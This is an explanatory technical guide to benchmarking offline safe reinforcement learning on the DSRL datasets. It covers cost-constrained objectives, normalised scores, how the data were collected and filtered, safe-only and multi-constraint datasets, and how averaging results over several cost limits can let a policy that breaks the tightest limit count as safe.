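# How to benchmark offline safe reinforcement learning fairly

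## What an offline safe RL benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions using a numerical score as feedback. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and observes the next state. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. Normally the agent improves its policy by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it must learn a good policy only from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. Offline safe reinforcement learning, or offline safe RL, adds a second number at every step, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and a limit on how much cost the finished policy may accumulate.

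An offline safe RL benchmark consists of recorded datasets, simulators for running the trained policies, and rules for scoring those runs. Most papers in the field use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which has 38 tasks. In one of them, CarGoal1, a small simulated car must drive to a goal without crossing hazards.

The car's environment comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated environments built on an older suite from OpenAI. According to the suite's *Goal* documentation page, the car earns reward at each step in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal, loses reward for moving away, and gets a bonus on arrival. There are eight hazards and one vase on the ground, and the layout is random. An episode (one complete run) ends after 1,000 steps. Hazards are flat circles that the car can drive across, but each step inside one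 has a cost of 1. Hitting the vase has no cost. The reward return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the cost return is the sum of the costs, so a car that spends 15 steps inside hazards has a cost return of 15.

### Learning from a record

Through trial and error, the car would learn about hazards by driving into them. This is harmless in a simulator, but Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to driving and health care as fields where it would be dangerous for a half-trained policy to gather its own experience. The offline learner therefore works from trajectories, which are step-by-step logs of episodes produced by another policy or mixture of policies, called the behaviour policy.

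The simplest way to use such a log is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. A network learns to predict the recorded actions from the recorded states. It needs neither reward nor cost, and the car drives roughly as well, and as safely, as the drivers it copied. But small errors compound, because one mistake can put the car in a state no recorded driver reached. Its error rate there is unknown, and it may go on making mistakes until the episode ends. Suppose the network copies an ideal driver and errs in one state out of 10,000 when the states resemble those in the data. If it could also train on correctly labelled states from its own driving, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes would grow as Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε the error rate. For the car, that is 0.1 mistakes per episode. Levine and colleagues show that with only the fixed log, the best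 possible bound grows as H²ε, which is 100 mistakes per episode (both bounds leave out a constant).

Cloning at least stays close to the data. To do better than the recorded drivers, a policy has to act differently from them, so the learner must estimate the outcomes of actions that the data don't cover. If every recorded car passed a cluster of hazards on the left, the learner can only guess how safe it is to pass on the right. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the new policy encounters is called distribution shift. Optimisation makes the problem worse because the learner favours actions with good estimated outcomes, and some of these actions look good only because the estimates are wrong. A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy.

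### The objective

Formally, the car's task is a constrained Markov decision process. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind DSRL, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, c, μ₀). S is the set of states, for the car a list of 72 numbers, and A is the set of actions, two numbers per step. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The functions r and c assign reward and cost, with c never negative, and μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. A policy π, run for an episode of at most T steps, produces a trajectory τ with reward return R(τ) = r₁ + … + r_T and cost return C(τ) = c₁ + … + c_T. The aim is to find the policy that solves

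maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E is the average over the trajectories that π would produce, and κ is the cost limit. Many papers call κ the cost threshold or the budget. These sums are undiscounted, so a hazard at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1. Some papers state the problem with discounted sums, which multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a hazard 500 steps ahead counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one, so a policy can meet a discounted limit and still break the undiscounted one.

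OpenAI's 2019 *Safety Gym* announcement uses a self-driving car to explain why one would set a limit on cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. The car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine too low, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that no one can check in advance which fine corresponds to which level of safety. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. By that logic, under a limit of 20, a car with a cost return of 5 has no advantage over one with 15 if they earn the same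 reward.

### Average limits and zero-violation limits

The constraint above restricts only the average. If κ = 20, a car can complete five episodes without touching a hazard, spend 120 steps inside hazards in the sixth, and still satisfy the constraint, because its average is exactly 20. (DSRL lists 120 as the maximum cost return in its CarGoal1 data.)

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call this a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use. They instead use a hard constraint, which allows no violation at any state. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the same requirement as an expected cost of zero. Because costs are never negative, every episode must have zero cost for the average to be zero, so the hard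 constraint is the special case κ = 0.

That special case is hard to learn. In some states, no action is safe, for instance when the car is already rolling fast at the edge of a hazard. A learned estimate of future cost is also almost never exactly zero, so requiring zero rules out nearly every policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by estimating the worst future violation, on a scale that is negative when the car stays clear of hazards. Hard constraints also make policies cautious. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) therefore uses the soft version, which allows more policies, including some that earn more reward.

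Some constraints fall in between. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) applies the budget to each trajectory separately, so the car above would fail on its sixth drive. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes.

DSRL judges safety by average cost, whichever constraint a method was built to meet. Wang and Zhang train their method for zero cost and report that it meets the average-cost limit on all 17 DSRL tasks they tried. Ranking the methods that meet this limit by reward penalises such a method for its caution and ignores its stricter guarantee.

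### Two normalised scores

A reward return of 26 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the task. DSRL therefore rescales both returns:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

R and C are the tested policy's average reward and cost returns. r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward returns recorded for the task. Both are fixed for each task, so removing data from a dataset doesn't change the scale.

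Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's task has r_min = 5, r_max = 40 and κ = 20, and that a policy averages R = 26 and C = 15. Its normalised reward is (26 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 0.6, so its return is 60% of the way from the worst reference return to the best. Its normalised cost is 15 / 20 = 0.75, so it has used 75% of its allowance. If C were 25, the normalised cost would be 1.25, which is 25% over the limit. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, a rule used in, for example, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The division fails when κ = 0, so DSRL adds a small positive number to both C and κ.

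The reward formula comes from D4RL, a 2020 benchmark for ordinary offline RL, but uses different anchors. In D4RL, 0 is the average return of random actions and 100 is the average return of an expert. Liu, Guo and colleagues also multiplied by 100 in the 2023 preprint of the DSRL paper, but dropped the factor in the 2024 journal version. A reward of 60 in an older table can therefore be the same result as 0.6 in a newer one.

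### What was missing before DSRL

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, had already worked out much of how to benchmark offline learning. They supplied datasets from planners, human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and partly trained agents, and paired each with a simulator for the final test. They chose simulators as a compromise, because testing on real systems is hard to standardise and off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's returns from recorded data without running it, was too unreliable. They note that in a 2017 advertising contest that used off-policy evaluation, the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset. *Minari* (2026), a library that hosts such datasets, still carries 31 of D4RL's. But D4RL was built to measure reward alone, and if the car's task were scored that way, a car that drove through every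 hazard on its way to the goal could come first.

Safety Gym provided 18 constrained environments with hazards and costs, in which agents learned by acting, but it included no recorded data. One of its three recommended measures, the average cost over the whole of training, is meaningless for an offline learner, which takes no steps in the environment during training.

Liu and colleagues filled the gap with three software packages. FSRL trains safe RL agents online to generate data. DSRL stores that data, which contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (similar robots, shorter episodes) and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. OSRL contains code for the baseline methods. DSRL's interface copies D4RL's but adds an array of costs alongside the rewards. Functions in the DSRL code repository set the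 cost limit and return both normalised scores.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in late 2026, though not always the same tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) uses re-curated versions of all 38 tasks, Wang and Zhang use 17, and *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses 15.

### What remains to be decided, and why the limit matters

Researchers who use the same download still have several choices to make. The choice of data matters because logs of careful and reckless drivers favour different methods. The method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) even learns from data with no unsafe examples. Cost limits matter too, since a car with an average cost of 25 is unsafe at a limit of κ = 20 but comfortably safe at κ = 40. Researchers also have to decide which baselines to run and whose code to trust. Tuning also involves a choice, because every trial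 run in the simulator gives the researcher information that a truly offline learner wouldn't have. Finally, researchers have to decide how to compare methods using both reward and cost on each task.

Ordinary offline RL involves most of these choices too, but its score is continuous. In the invented example, a 5% error that lowers the car's reward return from 26 to 24.7 reduces its normalised reward from 0.6 to 0.56, and the ranking may not change. If the policy's true cost return is 21 and the learner underestimates it by the same 5%, the estimate is 19.95. The learner accepts the policy because this estimate is within the limit, but the policy fails the safety test. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so their rule places this car below one that stays motionless in a safe spot.

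Liu and colleagues see this asymmetry in their experiments. They write that small biases in value estimates rarely matter in standard offline RL, but that under a cost limit, underestimating the cost produces an unsafe policy and overestimating it produces an overly cautious one. According to Zheng and colleagues, one reason the errors grow is that many methods train the reward estimate, the cost estimate, the policy and the penalty weight together, so a small error in one adds to the errors in the others.

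In the DSRL results that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, two baselines fell on either side of the safety limit, a normalised cost of 1, on CarGoal2, a harder version of the car's task. COptiDICE had a normalised cost of 0.91 and a reward of 0.25, and BEAR-Lag had a cost of 1.01 and a reward of 0.28. COptiDICE therefore counts as safe and BEAR-Lag as unsafe, although the standard deviations of their costs, over 180 test episodes each, were 0.41 and 0.62. Newer methods keep within the limit more often. *DexDICE* reports doing so on 31 of the 38 re-curated tasks, and Wang and Zhang on all 17 of theirs. But a small change in cost can still move a method from unsafe to safe, which magnifies any difference in how carefully researchers treat their own method and its rivals. Suppose two methods both start at a normalised cost of 1.05. A few extra rounds of tuning bring the researchers' own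 method down to 0.95, while the rival stays on its default settings. The published table then shows one safe method and one unsafe one, although the tuning may be the only difference between them.

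## Building the dataset

All the methods in a comparison learn from the same dataset, so the data can determine much of their ranking before any tuning. If most of the recorded cars reached the goal quickly and stayed out of the hazards, a method only has to copy them to do well. If only the slow cars stayed out of the hazards, a method has to combine parts of different drives to be both fast and safe. Each step of DSRL's collection procedure affects which of these cases the dataset resembles.

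### How DSRL collected its data

Liu and colleagues trained the data-generating agents with FSRL, a package of seven algorithms. Four of them combine a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, TRPO, DDPG or SAC) with a Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting fine from OpenAI's self-driving example. A PID controller, a feedback rule like the one in a car's cruise control, sets the fine based on how far the cost is over the limit now, how much excess has built up and how fast the excess is changing.

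The other three algorithms build the limit into the policy update itself. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) searches for the best small change to the policy that should still respect the limit. FOCOPS works out an ideal policy within the limit and then fits the neural network to it. CVPO takes the same two steps but can reuse old experience, whereas CPO and FOCOPS learn only from episodes that the current policy has just completed. Code quality matters because agents that can't keep within a low limit produce few safe trajectories. In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues write that many earlier implementations, including Safety Gym's version of CPO, fell short of their own benchmarks, and that they refined these implementations for FSRL.

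During training, the researchers gradually raised or lowered the cost limit. Suppose the car begins with a limit of 10 and learns to steer around the hazards. As the limit rises to 80 (both numbers are invented), the car cuts more corners and arrives sooner. Changing the limit produces trajectories at every level of cost in between, while a fixed limit would leave most of them near one value. The paper refers readers to the code for the real training configurations.

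The agents also had to keep exploring. Each agent's network outputs an average action and a standard deviation, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. The standard deviation normally shrinks during training until the agent does nearly the same thing every time. Liu and colleagues kept it above e⁻², or about 0.14, because an agent that has stopped exploring can't adapt when the limit changes. This randomness probably made the recorded drivers clumsier than necessary. A clone that always takes the average action avoids it, so the clone may drive better than the drivers it copied, although the DSRL experiments don't isolate this effect.

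Finally, the researchers merged the trajectories from all the runs on a task and applied a density filter, which removes some of the trajectories whose cost and reward returns are close to those of many others. They had already used the filter during collection, because storing every trajectory would have overflowed the memory, so they never had a complete, unfiltered record.

The data for the nine MetaDrive tasks, almost a quarter of the benchmark, come from drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for driving in traffic, instead of learned policies. The researchers varied the model's settings to make some drivers more aggressive than others. Cost in these tasks comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

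| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | Maximum episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 | 500 or 1,000 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | 11,399 | 1,000 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | 100 to 500 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

These figures, from the paper's summary, add up to 75,207 trajectories. The paper's task-by-task list has 15,384 trajectories for Bullet-Safety-Gym, 886 more than the summary. The BallCircle dataset has 886 trajectories, so the summary probably leaves that task out. The datasets differ a lot in size. CarRun has 651 trajectories of at most 200 steps, and AntCircle has 5,728 of at most 500. The car's task, CarGoal1, has 1,671 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps, or about 1.7 million steps in total.

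For each step, DSRL stores the observation, next observation, action, reward, cost and two flags, terminal and timeout. The terminal flag marks an episode that ended because of an event such as a fall, and the timeout flag marks one that reached the maximum length. A learner that estimates future cost needs to distinguish the two, because no more cost can follow a fall, but a car that runs out of time inside a hazard would have kept incurring cost. No field identifies the algorithm that collected the data or the cost limit it was under, so users can separate safe policies from unsafe ones only by their results.

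### The cost-reward plot

Researchers usually show such a dataset as a cost-reward plot. Each trajectory is a dot, with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its reward return on the vertical axis. For example, a drive with 15 steps inside hazards and a reward return of 26 is a dot at (15, 26). A wide spread of dots means that the drivers balanced speed and safety in many different ways. The upper edge of the dots, called the reward frontier, is the highest reward return recorded at each cost return.

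A vertical line at the cost limit makes the plot easier to read. Dots at the upper left are drives with high reward and a cost within the limit, which a method could simply copy. Dots at the upper right are drives with high reward but a cost over the limit. In a 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues call these trajectories tempting because they can draw a learner towards risky behaviour.

The frontier's shape depends on the task. In Bullet-Safety-Gym and the velocity tasks, it generally rises with cost. Those tasks involve little randomness, and in a velocity task a robot that runs faster earns more reward and breaks its speed limit more often. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal, Button and Push tasks, Liu and colleagues find no clear trend. The layout is random, so some cars start with a clear path to the goal and reach it without touching a hazard, even if they drive carelessly. The trade-off between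 reward and cost still appears in the training curves of the agents that produced the data, because each point on those curves averages several episodes.

Each dot in the plot is a single episode, but the cost limit applies to a policy's average. A cluster of dots with high reward and no cost may come from a skilled policy or from a reckless policy's lucky episodes. A method that copies the best-looking episodes may therefore learn reckless behavior that incurs cost on an ordinary layout. The plot also reduces each episode to two numbers, reward and cost, so cars that pass the hazards on opposite sides can land on the same dot.

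### What thinning does to the data

The density filter can make an unsafe driver look safe, even though every trajectory it keeps is genuine. Suppose a reckless driver completes 1,000 episodes, with a cost return of 60 in 950 of them and 0 in the other 50, thanks to a lucky layout. Its true average cost is 57. If the filter keeps at most 50 trajectories from any region of the plot, the log holds 50 drives with a cost of 60 and 50 with a cost of 0. The average cost in the log is then 30, which is under a limit of 40 that the driver actually exceeds on average.

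Liu and colleagues don't measure this effect, and its size in DSRL is unknown. But it follows from selecting trajectories by their outcome, and it should be strongest where luck matters most, as in the Goal tasks. Much of the luck in those tasks comes from the starting layout, so the thinned data would contain too many easy layouts. A method that estimates a policy's cost by averaging over the recorded starting states would then underestimate it.

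Thinning can also remove useful information. The filter treats trajectories with nearly equal returns as redundant, but Liu and colleagues concede that some of those it discards may not be. For example, if it drops every trajectory in which a car passes on the right because those that pass on the left have the same returns, the learner has no data on passing on the right. The dataset still covers a wide range of returns but fewer actions.

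Thinning is meant to correct an imbalance in the raw training data. An agent that has settled on one way of driving repeats it for thousands of episodes, which would otherwise fill most of every training batch. To keep this benefit while limiting the harm, the collector could store, with each surviving trajectory, the number of similar ones that the filter removed. Users could then restore the original proportions by weighting the trajectories.

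### Whose behaviour to record

Mixing data from many learned policies, as DSRL does for most tasks, lets one dataset serve several cost limits, and anyone with the code and the simulator can collect more. But these policies were all optimised for the same reward and cost that the benchmark uses for scoring. People and industrial controllers have other aims and make other mistakes, so a method that does well on these data may not do well on data from them.

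The simplest alternative is to record data from a single safe expert. Behavior cloning then reproduces the expert, which leaves more elaborate methods little room to do better. The data also include almost no behavior that exceeds the cost limit, so methods that learn from cost have little to learn from.

Training replay is the complete history of one agent's learning, from its first attempts to its final policy. It contains many failures, but the mix depends on how fast the agent learned. If it mastered the task early, most of the log is competent driving. DSRL's data from learning agents resemble replay, since the researchers recorded the agents while the limit was still changing, but the data come from many runs and the density filter evens out the mix.

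Logs from people or working systems are the closest to what an offline method would meet in practice, and they tend to be cautious. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* gives the example of a robot whose operators stop it whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The log contains no collision, and its last state counts as safe even though the robot would have hit the obstacle a moment later. *NeoRL-2* (2025), a benchmark for offline RL in general, imitates the logs of working systems in seven simulated tasks. It includes very conservative data, actions with delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety constraints. The offline methods its designers tested often failed to beat the policy that had produced the data. A safe RL benchmark built on such logs should therefore report the behaviour policy's reward and cost next to those of the methods, so that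 readers can tell whether learning helped.

### When copying is enough

Imitation works better on a dataset when more of its trajectories are both safe and high in reward. CarRun is an extreme case. DSRL lists 40 as the highest cost return in its CarRun data, and 40 is also one of the cost limits at which it tests methods on this task, so every recorded trajectory is safe at that limit. In the results that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, cloning the whole dataset (BC-All) gave a normalised reward of 0.97 and a normalised cost of 0.33. The best safe method, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), reached a normalised reward of 0.99. CDT predicts each action from the recent history, a target reward and the remaining cost allowance.

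On AntVelocity, BC-All and BC-Safe both had a reward of 0.98, but their costs were 3.72 and 0.29. BC-Safe clones only the trajectories within the limit, and removing the unsafe ones eliminated the violations without reducing the reward. A clone earns roughly what its examples earned, so the safe trajectories in this dataset must earn about as much as the unsafe ones. No other safe method had a higher reward than BC-Safe.

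On DroneRun, BC-Safe, which imitates only safe trajectories, had a reward of 0.28, well below CDT's 0.63. Both were safe. CDT also learns by imitation, but it trains on the unsafe trajectories as well and uses the cost allowance to choose what to imitate.

These scores are out of date as a ranking of methods, since newer ones such as *DexDICE* keep within the limit on most tasks. But the high scores of plain cloning also reflect the data, and they are still informative about it. A new method can't show much on CarRun if copying everything already gives 0.97. A benchmark designer who wants to test more than imitation has to choose tasks where BC-Safe leaves room for improvement, or change the data.

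### Three filters for changing the data

DSRL includes filters for this purpose, which users can combine and apply after downloading a dataset. The filters are deterministic, so the same settings always produce the same data. Liu and colleagues tested their baselines with each filter and averaged the results separately for the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their results apply to methods from 2022 and 2023, but the filters work with any method.

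The density filter varies the amount of data. Most baselines had lower costs when trained on a larger share of the trajectories. The safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on how much data they had. BCQ-Lag restricts the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones and adds a Lagrange multiplier, while CPQ treats actions outside the data as unsafe. CDT still performed well with sparse data. A comparison on full datasets can therefore make BCQ-Lag and CPQ look better than they would be on a small log.

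The partial discarding filter removes all trajectories within a chosen rectangle of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues used it to make two altered versions of each dataset:

- For the "tempting" dataset, they looked at the lower half of the cost range and discarded the upper half of the trajectories by reward. The safe drives that remain are poor ones, and the good drives that remain are costly.
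- For the "low-reward" dataset, they made the same cut in the upper half of the cost range. The good safe drives are still there, but the reckless drives no longer earn much.

In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the tempting data usually led to policies with high reward and high cost, while the low-reward data tended to make policies safer. Liu and colleagues describe these as general tendencies and do not single out any method.

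The two versions test different abilities. The tempting filter removes the trajectories that would be most useful for BC-Safe to copy, so a method can earn a high reward within the limit only by combining good stretches of different drives or by going beyond the data. The low-reward filter keeps BC-Safe's best examples and removes the main reason to break the limit, so it should favour imitation. This follows from where the rectangles lie, and a researcher can check it on any task by training BC-Safe on both versions. Nobody knows how much reward a safe policy could still earn from tempting data, so a low score may be a failure of the method or the best possible result.

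The noise filter creates false successes by altering the records of a small percentage of the high-cost trajectories, so that their cost return falls below the limit and their reward return becomes high. A car that spent 120 steps inside hazards might then appear in the log as fast and safe. Liu and colleagues tested the filter at 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%, and several methods got much worse. They give the example of CPQ, which lost a substantial amount of reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks while its cost rose. The plot of this experiment in the main text of the 2023 preprint contains an error, and the corrected version is in the appendix.

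BC-Safe is exposed to this noise because it trains on every trajectory whose recorded cost is within the limit, including those the noise filter has rewritten to look successful. The lucky drives in the Goal tasks are a milder problem. Their labels are true, and the recorded observations show a clear path, so a learner can at least link the good result to what was observed. In a rewritten drive, the observations still show the car among the hazards, which contradicts the label.

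### Data without violations

The 2024 filters leave many unsafe trajectories in the data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, from May 2026, removes everything unsafe from the DSRL data for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The researchers deliberately kept states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, such as the car rolling fast at the edge of a hazard. With the violations deleted, nothing in the log distinguishes these states from harmless ones. The researchers also set aside 100 unsafe samples per task.

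They then trained existing methods on the safe-only data and tested them at a cost limit of 10, half the lowest limit that DSRL uses for these tasks. Plain behaviour cloning was unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average normalised cost of 4.44. Copying only safe behaviour therefore does not guarantee a safe policy, because the clone's small errors compound and the data has no examples of how to recover.

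FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, was also unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of 10.70, more than twice the clone's. FISOR learns from the data which states lead to violations and maximizes reward in the others. When the data contain no violations, it treats every state as acceptable and maximizes reward alone. An extra experiment on an Ant Circle task supports this explanation. FISOR often violated the constraint when trained on only safe data, but a version with access to many unsafe samples performed well.

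The researchers' remedy, PROCO, generates the missing examples. The researchers give a large language model a plain-language description of the safety rule, and it writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The program must be stricter than the rule, flagging all 100 of the reserved unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it misses either target, the researchers send the model the figures and ask for a new version, up to ten times. In one of the Push tasks, the rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program used that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third and final version used 0.45 metres.

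PROCO also trains a model of the simulator on the safe data. Starting from recorded states, it predicts the result of slightly randomised actions, applies the labelling program and keeps the predictions that end in a violation. An existing method then learns from these artificial violations which states to avoid. The researchers tried this with FISOR and with two other recent methods, CAPS and LSPC:

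| Method | Safe tasks out of 17, alone → with PROCO | Average normalised reward | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 |

The gain in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. The comparison is also uneven, because PROCO has a description of the safety rule and 100 unsafe samples to check it against, and the plain methods have neither. One of the researchers' experiments gives some indication of how much this extra information helps. They dropped the simulator model and only relabelled the recorded states with the program. On CarGoal1, FISOR was then safe, with a cost of 0.37, and its reward of 0.27 was twice that of the full method (0.13). On PointGoal1 the relabelling was not enough, and the cost stayed at 2.41. A fair table for safe-only data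 would include a relabelled version of every baseline.

The researchers also put some of the unsafe data back. With 10% of it restored, FISOR's average cost fell to about 7, while PROCO's stayed near 0.75. FISOR's result hardly depended on which 10% they drew (6.75, 6.89 and 7.05 in three draws). PROCO was much safer while unsafe data was scarce. With all of it restored, PROCO was still safer but earned less reward. A ranking made on DSRL's full datasets is therefore a poor guide to which method to use on a log with little unsafe data, and benchmarks should report the share of unsafe data alongside their results.

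### Several constraints at once

DSRL records one cost per step, but a real car has to both avoid obstacles and keep to a speed limit. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks with two or three constraints to Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. The two-constraint tasks limit collisions (or crossing a boundary) and driving too fast. The three-constraint tasks also limit driving too slowly. The trajectories come from DSRL, which has only one cost field, so anyone who builds such a dataset has to derive the extra costs from the recorded states or collect new data, and should publish the rule for computing them.

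Each constraint has its own limit, so Ni and colleagues score a policy by dividing each cost return by its limit and taking the largest ratio. Suppose a car uses 15 of its 20 allowed hazard steps, a ratio of 0.75, and has a speeding cost of 12 under a limit of 10, a ratio of 1.2. Its score is 1.2, which is above 1, so the policy is unsafe. Averaging the two ratios would give 0.98 and hide the speeding violation.

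Ni and colleagues' method, CORMA, is a sequence model like CDT, with a remaining allowance for every constraint. A separate small network for each constraint estimates how much reward is realistic, and another network combines the estimates into one target. In October 2026, they reported that CORMA kept within all limits on the ten tasks in their main comparison. They also tested six tasks in more detail, with five combinations of limits each. CORMA kept within the limits in all 15 two-constraint cases and in 11 of the 15 three-constraint cases, and it exceeded a limit by at most 9%. Several older methods did well with two constraints but broke the limits more often with three.

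A further experiment, the most useful one for dataset design, removed every trajectory that met all the limits, which is the reverse of the safe-only design. Each remaining drive breaks at least one limit, so BC-Safe would have nothing to train on. To meet all the limits, a method has to combine careful steering from one drive with moderate speed from another, which researchers call trajectory stitching.

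Ni and colleagues compared four models on 12 such tasks. CORMA was safe on all of them, with an average score of 0.97. A version with a transformer in place of CORMA's action network was safe on five. CDT, adapted to several constraints, was safe on one and averaged 1.52. Yet the average rewards of these three models were almost identical, between 80.2 and 80.4 on a scale of 100, so comparing reward alone would have shown almost no difference between them. The comparison is narrow, though, because all four are sequence models that Ni and colleagues built or adapted themselves. It leaves out methods that learn value estimates, which are natural candidates for stitching because they can pass information between trajectories that go through similar states.

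The share of safe trajectories is also harder to judge when there are several constraints. If half the drives meet the collision limit and 40% meet the speed limit, the share that meets both can be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and separate plots for each cost can't show which. One solution is a single cost-reward plot with each drive's largest ratio of cost to limit on the horizontal axis, so that the safe drives are those at or below 1.

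### What a dataset release should document

A reader needs the following information to judge what a dataset rewards and to rebuild it:

- The behaviour policies. The release should name each algorithm, rule or group of people behind the data, give the amount of added noise and label every trajectory with its source. It should also give each policy's average reward and cost over unfiltered episodes, since the plot can't separate skill from luck.
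- The cost limits during collection, including the schedule if they moved. Readers can then see whether a test limit lies inside the range that the recorded drivers practised or outside it.
- The cost-reward plot, before and after thinning if the raw data exist, with a line at each test limit.
- The share of trajectories within each test limit. DSRL's task list gives the highest cost return per dataset, which is enough to show that every CarRun trajectory meets a limit of 40, but not how many meet a limit of 10. For several constraints, the share that meets all of them together matters most.
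- The filter settings, in the order of use, and the reference returns for normalising reward. Suppose the recorded rewards run from 5 to 40, and a filter removes everything above 32. A policy with a reward return of 26 scores 0.6 on the original scale and 0.78 if someone recomputes the scale from the filtered data. DSRL's fixed reference returns prevent this.
- The versions of the data, the filter code and the simulators. DSRL's instructions install MetaDrive from the main branch of a separate code repository, which its owner can change at any time. Two researchers who follow the same instructions a year apart may test their policies in different simulators, so each of them should record the exact revision.

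## Setting the cost limits

Whoever runs the comparison has to choose the cost limit, because the dataset records costs but doesn't specify how much is acceptable. Papers that use the same DSRL downloads have set limits from 5 to 80. This choice can determine which methods meet the limit before anyone compares their rewards.

### Three limits, one average

Earlier studies of safe RL usually tested a method at one cost limit. Liu and colleagues test each method at three limits and call this constraint variation evaluation. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. At each limit, they run the policies from three random seeds for 20 episodes each and divide the cost returns by that limit. They then average over the three limits to get one reward and one cost per method and task.

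Liu and colleagues average results over several cost limits mainly to test versatility, since a method that copes with one limit may fail at another. Low and high limits also pose different problems. Few recorded trajectories meet a low limit, and many of the others earn more reward, which can lead a method to exceed the limit. A high limit leaves plenty of safe trajectories to learn from. Liu and colleagues liken their average to average precision and the area under a curve, two standard scores that summarise a classifier over all its decision thresholds.

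The comparison with classifier thresholds works for reward but not for cost. A classifier's gain in precision at one threshold can reasonably make up for a loss at another. But a cost limit is pass or fail, so a policy that exceeds a customer's limit of 20 is no use to that customer, even if it would have stayed far below a limit of 80.

### Policies that pass only on average

Suppose a car's policy ignores the limit and always has a cost return of 34. Its normalised cost is 1.70 at a limit of 20, 0.85 at 40 and 0.425 at 80. The average is 0.99, so the policy counts as safe in the table, although it breaks the tightest limit by 70%. Two other invented policies show that the average can also fail better ones:

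| Policy | Cost returns at limits 20, 40 and 80 | Normalised costs | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the limit | 34, 34, 34 | 1.70, 0.85, 0.425 | 0.99 | Safe |
| Overshoots every limit by 5% | 21, 42, 84 | 1.05, 1.05, 1.05 | 1.05 | Unsafe |
| Keeps the two lower limits, overshoots the highest | 18, 36, 100 | 0.90, 0.90, 1.25 | 1.02 | Unsafe |

For a policy with the same cost return C at every limit, the average is

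(C/20 + C/40 + C/80) / 3 = 7C/240 ≈ C/34.3

The three-limit test is then equivalent to a test at a single limit of 34.3, the harmonic mean of the three. For Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, the equivalent limit is 17.1. By the same formula, if a method in a published table ignores the limit and its average is between 0.58 and 1, it counts as safe but breaks the tightest limit.

BC-All clones the whole dataset and doesn't use the cost limit in training, so its expected cost return is the same at every limit. In the 2024 DSRL results, its normalised cost on PointGoal1 averages 0.95 across the limits, which counts as safe because it is below 1. That average implies a cost return of about 33, or normalised costs of 1.63, 0.81 and 0.41 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. BC-All counts as safe on seven of the 38 tasks, but by the same calculation it exceeds the limit of 20 on four of them (PointGoal1,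 PointPush1, PointPush2 and CarPush2).

Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.95 on PointGoal1 with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the scores at the three cost limits (1.63, 0.81 and 0.41) have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The published standard deviation almost certainly leaves out the differences between limits.

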